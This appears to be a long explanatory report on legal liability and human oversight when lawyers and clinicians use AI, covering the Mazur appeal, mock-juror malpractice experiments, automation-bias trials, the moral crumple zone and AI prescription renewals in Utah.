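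In September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm this caused, because firms routinely delegate such work and doing so might be a criminal offence.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026, on an appeal by the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, a professional body for lawyers who often qualify by working in firms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court reasoned that an unauthorised person can perform the tasks for an authorised individual, provided that the individual keeps responsibility for them. The authorised individual is then the one carrying on the litigation. Sheldon had considered who performed the task rather than on whose behalf, and under whose responsibility,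 they performed it.

The authorised individual must properly direct, manage, supervise and control the work, not just be responsible for it in name. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) highlights Lady Justice Andrews' caution about arrangements with little real supervision, and notes that the court left the detailed requirements to regulators. The result is close to the American Bar Association's model rules, which let lawyers delegate work to paralegals if they supervise it and retain responsibility.

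### Could a solicitor delegate litigation to AI?

*Mazur* was about human staff, so applying it to AI requires inference, but the reasoning seems to carry over quite easily. If a solicitor directs an AI system to draft and issue a claim, checks the result and remains responsible, the solicitor is conducting the litigation. The AI system is not a person, so it cannot be the unauthorised person whom the Act forbids to conduct litigation.

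AI is harder to compare with a paralegal when it comes to supervision. A paralegal can notice that a client sounds confused and ask the solicitor what to do, and may lose their career by hiding a mistake. The Solicitors Regulation Authority can also restrict unqualified staff from working in law firms. When a solicitor delegates to AI instead, only the solicitor has something to lose. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand closer control of the AI, although a well-tested system might make fewer mistakes than a new paralegal.

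Scale could weaken the comparison further. A solicitor supervising an AI agent that issues 500 debt claims a day would have less than a minute for each, even if they did nothing else for eight hours. Testing the agent thoroughly and reviewing a sample of its work might satisfy a regulator for routine letters, much as Opinion 512 allows for contract summaries. That approach would be harder to defend for claims that could lead to a court judgment against someone.

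If supervision became a formality, the criminal offence might not apply. A paralegal who ran cases alone could commit it, but an AI system could not, and the solicitor is already authorised. The solicitor would more likely face professional discipline and negligence claims. A company that ran the same AI system without any solicitor would raise the separate problem of unauthorised practice.

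## How do jurors and medical experts judge clinicians who follow or reject AI?

Unlike lawyers, doctors have hardly ever faced a court ruling that depended on AI. Richard Anderson, who runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the average radiologist can expect a malpractice claim about once every seven years. The parties usually settle in private, and the few cases that go to a jury take years.

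Researchers have instead used hypothetical cases. They write a short account of an injured patient, randomly vary a detail, such as whether the doctor followed the AI, and ask people acting as jurors or experts to judge the doctor. Because the rest of the story stays the same, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in the answers to that detail. The results are also relevant to settlements, since each side's offer depends on what it thinks a jury would do.

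### An unusual dose for ovarian cancer

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that American malpractice law might discourage doctors from taking unusual advice from AI. The law favours standard care, so a doctor who harmed a patient by following AI advice to depart from it would risk liability, while one who ignored the advice and gave the usual treatment would be safer. In their example, a hospital used AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer.

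*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. In the scenarios, an AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient every time. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Doctors who followed the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose averaged 5.09, while those who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose averaged 4.55.

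*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. American juries weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side. In German courts, the judge appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion on whether care was negligent is often decisive. The researchers therefore recruited German physicians to stand in for those experts, and German adults to show whether any difference came from nationality rather than medical training. They collected the data in 2023 and 2024, when the AI systems available to doctors were much weaker than they are now.

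The study again combined two kinds of advice with two responses, and each participant read one of the four resulting versions of the story. The researchers described the AI as the hospital's default system and told participants that the treatment had caused the patient's decline, so participants only had to judge whether the doctor's decision was reasonable. After excluding people who did not finish or who failed attention checks, the researchers analyzed responses from 1,202 of 2,291 American adults, 1,358 of 2,283 German adults and 248 of 387 German physicians.

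Both papers compared the ratings with four models of how people might assign liability:

- **Follow the AI:** only accepting or rejecting the advice matters.
- **Follow standard care:** only the treatment given matters, as the 2019 warning assumed.
- **Follow both:** each counts in the doctor's favour. Accepting standard advice earns the best rating and rejecting it the worst, because that doctor has departed from the AI and from standard care at once.
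- **Discretion:** neither matters much, because people defer to the doctor.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

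The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the follow-both model fits all three groups best. On average across the table's rows, following the AI added about 0.4 points among American adults, and giving the standard dose added about 0.3. Among German adults, following the AI added 0.2 points and the standard dose 0.3. Among German physicians, following the AI added 0.5 points and the standard dose 0.2, though the 0.2 was not statistically significant.

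The physicians rated following the AI's advice as highly when it recommended a nonstandard dose as when it recommended a standard one, so the follow-both model has weak support among them. Their ratings look more like the follow-the-AI model, although 248 people split into four groups are too few to settle the matter. The result is odd, since one might expect doctors to defend standard practice more firmly than the public does.

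The paper treats accepting and rejecting nonstandard AI advice as equivalent. Among American adults, the gap between the two was only 0.13 points, and the data rule out a large one. Among German physicians, the gap was 0.28 in favour of accepting, and the confidence interval extends to 0.67, so they may well have preferred following the AI.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in the 2020 American experiment to 0.71 in the 2023 one. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as the technology spread. Familiarity with chatbots that make things up may have lowered people's opinion of AI by 2023, but the two studies also used different recruitment companies and slightly different question wording.

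By 2023 every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, even for doctors who rejected standard advice. The ratings show which decisions look worse, but not how often a doctor would lose a case. The physicians were more generous than American adults, rating decisions 0.67 points higher on average. They came from four academic hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that they may lack the forensic experience of real court experts. In England a judge without a jury decides clinical negligence claims after hearing experts, and neither paper tested English judges.

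### When AI flagged what the radiologist missed

Choosing a dose involves weighing risks, whereas overlooking a brain bleed is an error. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published a study of this kind of error in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants, 652 in one case and 682 in the other, read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

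According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate, either the share of its all-clears that were wrong (the false omission rate) or the share of its alerts that were false alarms (the false discovery rate). The table gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

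| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were much more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this an "AI penalty". An AI system that also missed the abnormality did not significantly protect the radiologist from blame.

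Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case, where the false-alarm figure eliminated the penalty. In the cancer case, each group had only about 136 people, so gaps of six or seven points could easily be due to chance. The researchers think any reminder that AI makes mistakes makes jurors more forgiving. But the 1% figure might work differently, because jurors could reason that if an AI that rarely misses bleeds missed this one, it was probably hard to see.

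The rates in the experiment are close to real ones, at least for brain bleeds. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a tool used by a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Its figures imply that about 42% of the tool's alerts were false and a little over 1% of its all-clears were wrong.

A radiologist may have a stronger case for ignoring an AI alert than even a 50% false-alarm rate suggests. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found that radiologists missed 12 of roughly 1,100 bleeds inside the skull, and that the AI caught all 12. At that rate, radiologists would miss about one of the 112 bleeds in the British audit, where the software raised 69 false alarms. If they correctly dismissed all the false alarms, the AI would report a bleed that the radiologist did not see in about 70 scans, and only one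 of those scans would contain a bleed. The two studies covered different systems in different hospitals, so this ratio is only a rough guide. But a jury needs to know how often the AI is right when a radiologist has looked at the scan and disagrees, and an overall error rate does not measure that.

Jurors also see a biased sample of disagreements between clinicians and AI. A patient whose radiologist correctly dismissed a false alarm has no reason to sue, so the overrides that reach court are the ones that went wrong.

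### Reading the scan twice

In a later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's group kept the brain bleed and the correct AI alert but varied the radiologist's routine. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), doctors suspected a stroke and gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent damage.

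In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read one of two versions of a case in which an AI flagged a scan and the radiologist reported no bleed. The radiologist either read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, or read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

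The 53% is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the 2025 experiment, so a second reading may remove most of the AI penalty. This comparison is only approximate because the figures come from different studies. The design also cannot show whether jurors cared about the number of readings or about the radiologist forming an independent view before seeing the AI's.

A negligence case depends on whether the radiologist took care, so it makes sense that jurors were more lenient towards one who read the scan twice. But the patient suffered the same injury despite the second reading. A hospital could adopt double reading mainly for its effect on juries, and it would take more of radiologists' time whether or not they caught more bleeds.

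### A warning that someone ignored

The cancer-dose and radiology experiments both suggest that once an AI system's advice is in the patient's file, jurors expect a careful doctor to have a reason for rejecting it. The radiology results also suggest that contradicting the AI hurts a doctor more than agreeing with it helps. The cancer-dose experiments could not separate these two effects because they had no version without AI. In those experiments, following standard care partly protected a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice, but a radiologist who misses a visible bleed has no comparable alternative practice to cite.

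Hindsight probably contributes as well. The AI was right in the radiology cases, and Tobia and colleagues likewise interpret their own scenarios as ones where the AI was correct if a doctor rejected its advice and the patient was harmed. Jurors who know the AI was right may find it hard to imagine how the doctor could sensibly have doubted it. Bernstein told AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that he suspects many people also overestimate how accurate AI is.

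Jurors cannot make an AI system pay, so some of the blame they would give it may fall on people instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in stories about accidents involving generative AI, such as one about data loss and another about a weight-loss plan. About 36% gave the AI system a share. When participants were told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, that share often moved to the person using the system or to the victim. None of the stories concerned a doctor treating a patient, so the result may not carry over to a malpractice trial, where the user is a licensed professional with insurance. However, an Axios article, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than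 AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Doctors can also lose others' respect simply by using AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional colleague treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the colleague's clinical skill at an average of 5.93 out of 7 without AI, 3.79 when generative AI was the main decision-making tool, and 4.99 when it only checked the decision. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 American adults rated doctors as slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they used AI, even just for administration.

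The clinicians in Yang's study seem to disagree with the German physicians who approved of following AI because the two groups answered different questions. Yang's participants judged the skill of someone who had chosen to consult generative AI. The German physicians judged whether a decision was defensible after an injury, when the hospital already used the system routinely. Clinicians can therefore think a colleague less skilled for using AI and still consider it careless to ignore AI.

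### What a real trial would add

Each participant in these malpractice experiments read a brief story and answered alone. Real jurors hear days of evidence, including experts who disagree about the scan, the software and what a competent doctor would have done. Tobia and colleagues suggest that laypeople might side with experts who favour AI, but nobody knows whether they do. A defence expert could also explain false alarms more fully than is possible in one sentence of a story. Doctors win most malpractice verdicts in the United States, so the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI suggests that mock jurors are harsher than real ones. The differences between versions of a story are therefore better evidence than the percentages themselves.

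Jurors also deliberate, and researchers can include this step in their studies. In *Diverging Decisions?*, a study of jury procedures, mock jurors recorded their own views, argued the case for up to 30 minutes, and returned a group verdict. Discussion might correct misunderstandings about AI, but it might also magnify a small difference. If 56.3% of people favour the patient, about 56% of randomly chosen 12-person juries would start with a majority on the patient's side. If 72.9% do, about 92% of juries would. Earlier research has often found that a jury's initial majority prevails. If that happens in these cases, the penalty for contradicting AI could be larger in a courtroom than in the survey.

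### Does the risk push doctors into defensive medicine?

Defensive medicine means ordering tests, referrals or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about radiologists ordering follow-up scans they think unnecessary because AI flagged something. Patients would face anxiety and discomfort, and the health system would pay for the scans. Whether such follow-up is wasteful depends on the condition. Rescanning 70 patients to find one brain bleed could be well worth it, since a missed bleed can kill, but 70 lung biopsies to find one cancer would be harder to justify.

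Some doctors already worry that AI will be used against them. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one feared that a patient would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) interviewed ten physicians, one of whom worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. Some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a claimant's lawyer could find an ignored alert years later.

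The legal incentive to agree with AI has limits, though. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both how likely the patient is to be harmed and how jurors would judge the doctor if that happened. Suppose a doctor believes the AI's recommendation would harm 10 in 100 patients like this one, while another treatment would harm 4. Suppose too that jurors would find against half the doctors who followed the AI and three-quarters of those who overrode it. Following the AI would lead to five lost cases per 100 patients and overriding it to three. A doctor who can tell when the AI is wrong is therefore legally safer overriding it, even though jurors judge that choice more harshly.

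The economic model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) predicts that doctors will use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear being blamed for it. It predicts that they will use AI too much when liability is high, because the prospect of liability gives the AI company more reason to make its product accurate. Neither this paper nor the mock-jury studies measured doctors' actual behaviour.

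Evidence from doctors who work with AI is more reassuring than the juror studies. Before a National Health Service site introduced AI for chest X-rays, its radiologists named liability as their main legal worry, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*. Some were wary at first of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own first impression. About a third thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Both findings rely on self-reports, and radiologists might answer differently after a lawsuit.

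Liability might still be justified if it made doctors more careful with AI. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested a mild version of that idea on 96 licensed physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-5.2. Those who had read a statement making them fully responsible were right 59.6% of the time, against 59.2% for a control group. Physicians who saw a reminder of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed were right 71.7% of the time. Each group had only 24 physicians, and a statement on a screen is much less frightening than a lawsuit.

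## Can the person who signs off really check the AI?

Jurors and regulators expect a professional to catch an AI system's mistakes, and readers of a signed report assume that someone has tried. But a radiologist signs the same way whether she has 30 seconds for each scan or ten minutes. Critics argue that human review can become accountability in name only, because it provides someone to blame without making errors much rarer.

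### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person working alongside an automated system can similarly protect the system by absorbing the blame when it fails. The nearest operator is blamed despite having had little control over the system, and much less blame reaches the people who designed, bought or managed it.

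One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The safety system shut the reactor down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no gauge that directly measured how much cooling water was left. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. The operators made a bad decision, but designers had given them poor instruments, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

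Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had left her alone to monitor a car in which she seldom had to intervene.

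Doctors and solicitors are better placed than the safety driver because they have the training to judge an AI system's output, can usually reject it, and normally have an employer or insurer to pay the damages. But they are more exposed to discipline, so for licensed professionals the crumple zone is more likely to mean losing their career than paying large damages.

### Why checking can be harder than deciding

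Many laws let an organisation use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found little evidence that people can do the checking the policies assume. He also argued that the promise of human review makes institutions more willing to adopt bad tools.

In the research he reviewed, people erred in both directions. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

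Green thinks the difficulty is inherent in the job. An organisation usually buys a tool because it outperforms its staff on some task, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's mistakes. The organisation can also credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the reviewer when they don't. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had himself put the system's error rate at 96%.

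Green was writing about government, mostly about predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend. His claim that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one holds best for such predictions, because the reviewer has no answer to look up. It is much weaker for legal citations, because a lawyer may need an hour to find the right case but only two minutes to discover that a cited one does not exist. Reading a scan is closer to prediction, since the only way to check whether the software missed a brain bleed is to read the scan.

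### Blamed for following it, blamed for ignoring it

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers of Johns Hopkins and Shefali Patil of the University of Texas at Austin applied a similar criticism to medicine. They argued that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors but leave each doctor to work out when to override it. They called the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025).

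Doctors can make mistakes by following bad AI advice or dismissing good advice, and they often cannot see how the system reached its recommendation. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil adds that doctors have no control over which systems their hospital buys. She expects the pressure to cause burnout and, because anxious people second-guess themselves, more mistakes.

The experiments with mock jurors support this argument's claim about blame. The claim about mistakes is less certain, since Patil says that she and her co-authors are extrapolating from research on other kinds of work. The article also overstates the legal burden, since negligence law requires only reasonable care, though that may not reassure a doctor who fears a lawsuit.

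Myers, Patil and Lu-Myers propose remedies mostly for hospitals. They suggest checklists for evaluating AI advice, records of which uses of AI helped patients and which did not, and simulation training in which doctors can make mistakes safely. Texas McCombs' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025) describes this as a shift from individual performance to organisational support.

### Trials with planted errors

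Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice and seeing who notices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2023 mammography study as the clearest experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No hospital would knowingly keep a product that was wrong so often, so the effect may be a different size in practice.

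Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

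According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered a flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. About 70% of each group consulted the AI.

Those averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

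A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. A hospital can make checking easier by redesigning the screen, but the ratings came from other AI systems and would presumably miss mistakes all the models share.

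A professional who agrees with an AI's wrong answer may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians carry out 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with live AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, about seven in ten of the matching mistakes might have happened anyway, because hard cases can mislead both doctors and software. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

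There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. But the trial did not include planted errors to test whether doctors would catch them, and similar notes could also mean that the doctors ignored the chatbot.

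### Twelve errors with a signature

Suppose an AI product gives a practice 1,000 answers, of which 30 are wrong. A professional reviews every answer and catches and corrects 60% of the errors, or 18. The professional signs the other 12 and sends them to the client, who cannot tell them from the 988 correct ones. The professional is responsible for all 1,000.

Catching more errors takes more time. The example below assumes that each answer would take the professional ten minutes to produce without AI, about 167 hours in all, and that with AI the professional only has to check the answers. The catch rates are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which reviewers catch the obvious errors first.

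| Time per check | Errors caught | Errors signed | Hours spent checking | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 (20%) | 24 | 8 | 158 |
| 2 minutes | 18 (60%) | 12 | 33 | 133 |
| 5 minutes | 24 (80%) | 6 | 83 | 83 |
| 10 minutes | 27 (90%) | 3 | 167 | 0 |

Reviewing for five minutes instead of two catches six more errors and takes 50 more hours, or about eight hours per extra error. Reviewing for ten minutes instead of five takes about 28 hours per extra error and uses up all the time the AI saved. That could still be worthwhile if the errors are wrong drug doses, but hardly if they are clumsy sentences in a routine letter.

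The time saved can be small even before any extra checking. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial in which a language model barely improved 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning, also recorded how long they took. Those with the model averaged 519 seconds a case and those without it 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Even if that difference was not chance, one extra minute of checking per case would have erased it. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with AI took 10.7% longer. A practice that bought AI to save time has a reason to discourage that extra minute, and AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may review AI output less carefully to get the promised relief.

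A more accurate product does not necessarily help. If a new version made only 15 errors, but the reviewer grew so used to correct answers that they caught only 20% of the errors, 12 would still go out.

Reviewers also change answers that were right. If the professional in the example wrongly overruled 2% of the 970 correct answers, they would add about 19 errors to the 12 they missed. The practice would send out 31 wrong answers, one more than if nobody had checked. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues reflects the same concern. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the essay concluded that AI alone may soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than physicians or physician-controlled combinations of the two. The American Medical Association maintains that physicians "have to be in the loop" (Advisory Board, 2026).

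The reviewer could instead concentrate on the doubtful cases. Suppose the AI product marked its 200 least certain answers, and 24 of the 30 errors were among them. Ten minutes on each would take 33 hours, the same as two minutes on all 1,000. At a 90% catch rate, the reviewer would find about 22 of the 30 errors and miss eight. But the other 800 answers would go out unread, so a signature on them could only mean that someone had tested the product and accepted its error rate, as a laboratory director does.

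### What prescribers would accept

That arrangement works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners, whether such a system should be allowed to prescribe on its own. Utah is already piloting AI prescription renewals.

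Support for AI prescribing without clinician sign-off depended on the drug and the patient. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it if the patient's case was not complex and 14% if it was. For new prescriptions, and for refills of high-risk drugs, support was 5% or less. Most respondents were familiar with AI, and 86% used it in their work. About two-thirds said they would permit AI prescribing only if the system handed cases to a clinician when its confidence fell below a set threshold. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set that threshold.

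The respondents also read four stories in which an AI system issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. They rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5. In two stories the system acted without telling the clinician. In the other two it reported its confidence and referred the case to the clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Within each pair, the system's confidence was low in one story and high in the other.

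In every story, respondents on average held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals. The gap was narrowest when the system had reported low confidence and the clinician had approved the prescription anyway. In the referred cases, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points higher when the system had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they knowingly make a judgement under uncertainty. That is plausible, but the difference is small on a six-point scale and comes from an exploratory comparison.

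The averages may also understate how responsible respondents held clinicians to be. The score for individuals averages the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was always the lowest even though the patient had consented to the use of AI. A caption in the paper states that organisations were not rated higher when the system referred the case, which suggests that respondents may have held the clinician about as responsible as the organisations, or more so.

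The sample is another weakness, since LaRocco and colleagues recruited through email lists and most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. The cases were hypothetical, so respondents faced no consequences for blaming a fictional clinician. They also had a stake in the answers, since clinicians gain if hospitals and vendors bear more of the liability.

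### Someone who can say no

Even if reviewers miss many errors, holding them responsible may keep worse products out of use. One of LaRocco's respondents wrote that if clinicians were held responsible at all, they would never want to use AI. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) found a similar restraint in interviews with 20 people who build, install or use healthcare AI in the United States. Vendors market these systems as autonomous, but safety, regulation and liability keep them under almost total human supervision.

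Fear of liability can make a doctor reject a product that would have helped patients, and it only keeps out bad products if the person who carries the blame can refuse them. A surgeon who owns a clinic can decline to buy, but a hospital radiologist may find the software already installed, with a workload that assumes everyone uses it. If the hospital expects the radiologist to take the blame, this is another case of Elish's crumple zone, because the radiologist can't refuse the product. The hospital's own liability for choosing and monitoring its tools matters because it puts some of the risk on the people who sign the contract.

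In *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, Iong (2026) proposes that the treating clinician remain primarily liable when AI only assists, and that the organisations behind the system bear more responsibility as it acts with less supervision.

### What a real sign-off requires

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Beyond Automation* adds that a clinician also needs time, information and independence. Four of these conditions determine whether a professional can check the AI's output rather than only sign it off.

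**Time.** The practice has to allow time for checking when it sets workloads. In the example above, a manager who expects 1,000 answers to be checked in eight hours has in effect decided that 24 errors will go out, whatever the policy on human review. Any later inquiry should examine that decision as well as the reviewer's mistake.

**Competence.** The reviewer must be able to do the task without the AI and must know where the product tends to fail. Practices can measure this. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray stream to test whether screeners notice, and a clinic or law firm could plant known errors in its reviewers' queue and remove any they miss. Green similarly advises institutions to produce evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed human oversight work before adopting the algorithm.

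A reviewer who sees only the AI's conclusion can do little except decide whether it sounds right. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* holds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information, such as the images and history. A lawyer likewise needs the full judgment, not just a summary. It also helps to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. Mock jurors also viewed a radiologist more favorably for doing so.

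The professional must be able to reject an answer, decline to sign and get a faulty product withdrawn. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of AI-assisted hospital discharge notes for newborn babies, staff who could recognise or report a problem did not necessarily control the final decision or the routine that produced it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what authority to reverse it. Refusing must also be practical. A junior doctor who can reject the AI's answer only by writing a justification, finding a supervisor and falling an hour behind will probably accept some answers they doubt.

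## Who answers when AI advises the public with no professional in between?

A patient whose scan was read by a radiologist, even for only 30 seconds, knows whom to complain about. People who renew a prescription through an app or write a lawsuit with ChatGPT may never deal with a professional. If the advice harms them, someone else has to answer for it, and lawmakers have decided who that is for only a few services.

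### Prescription renewals for $4

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI health company, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. Doctronic's AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

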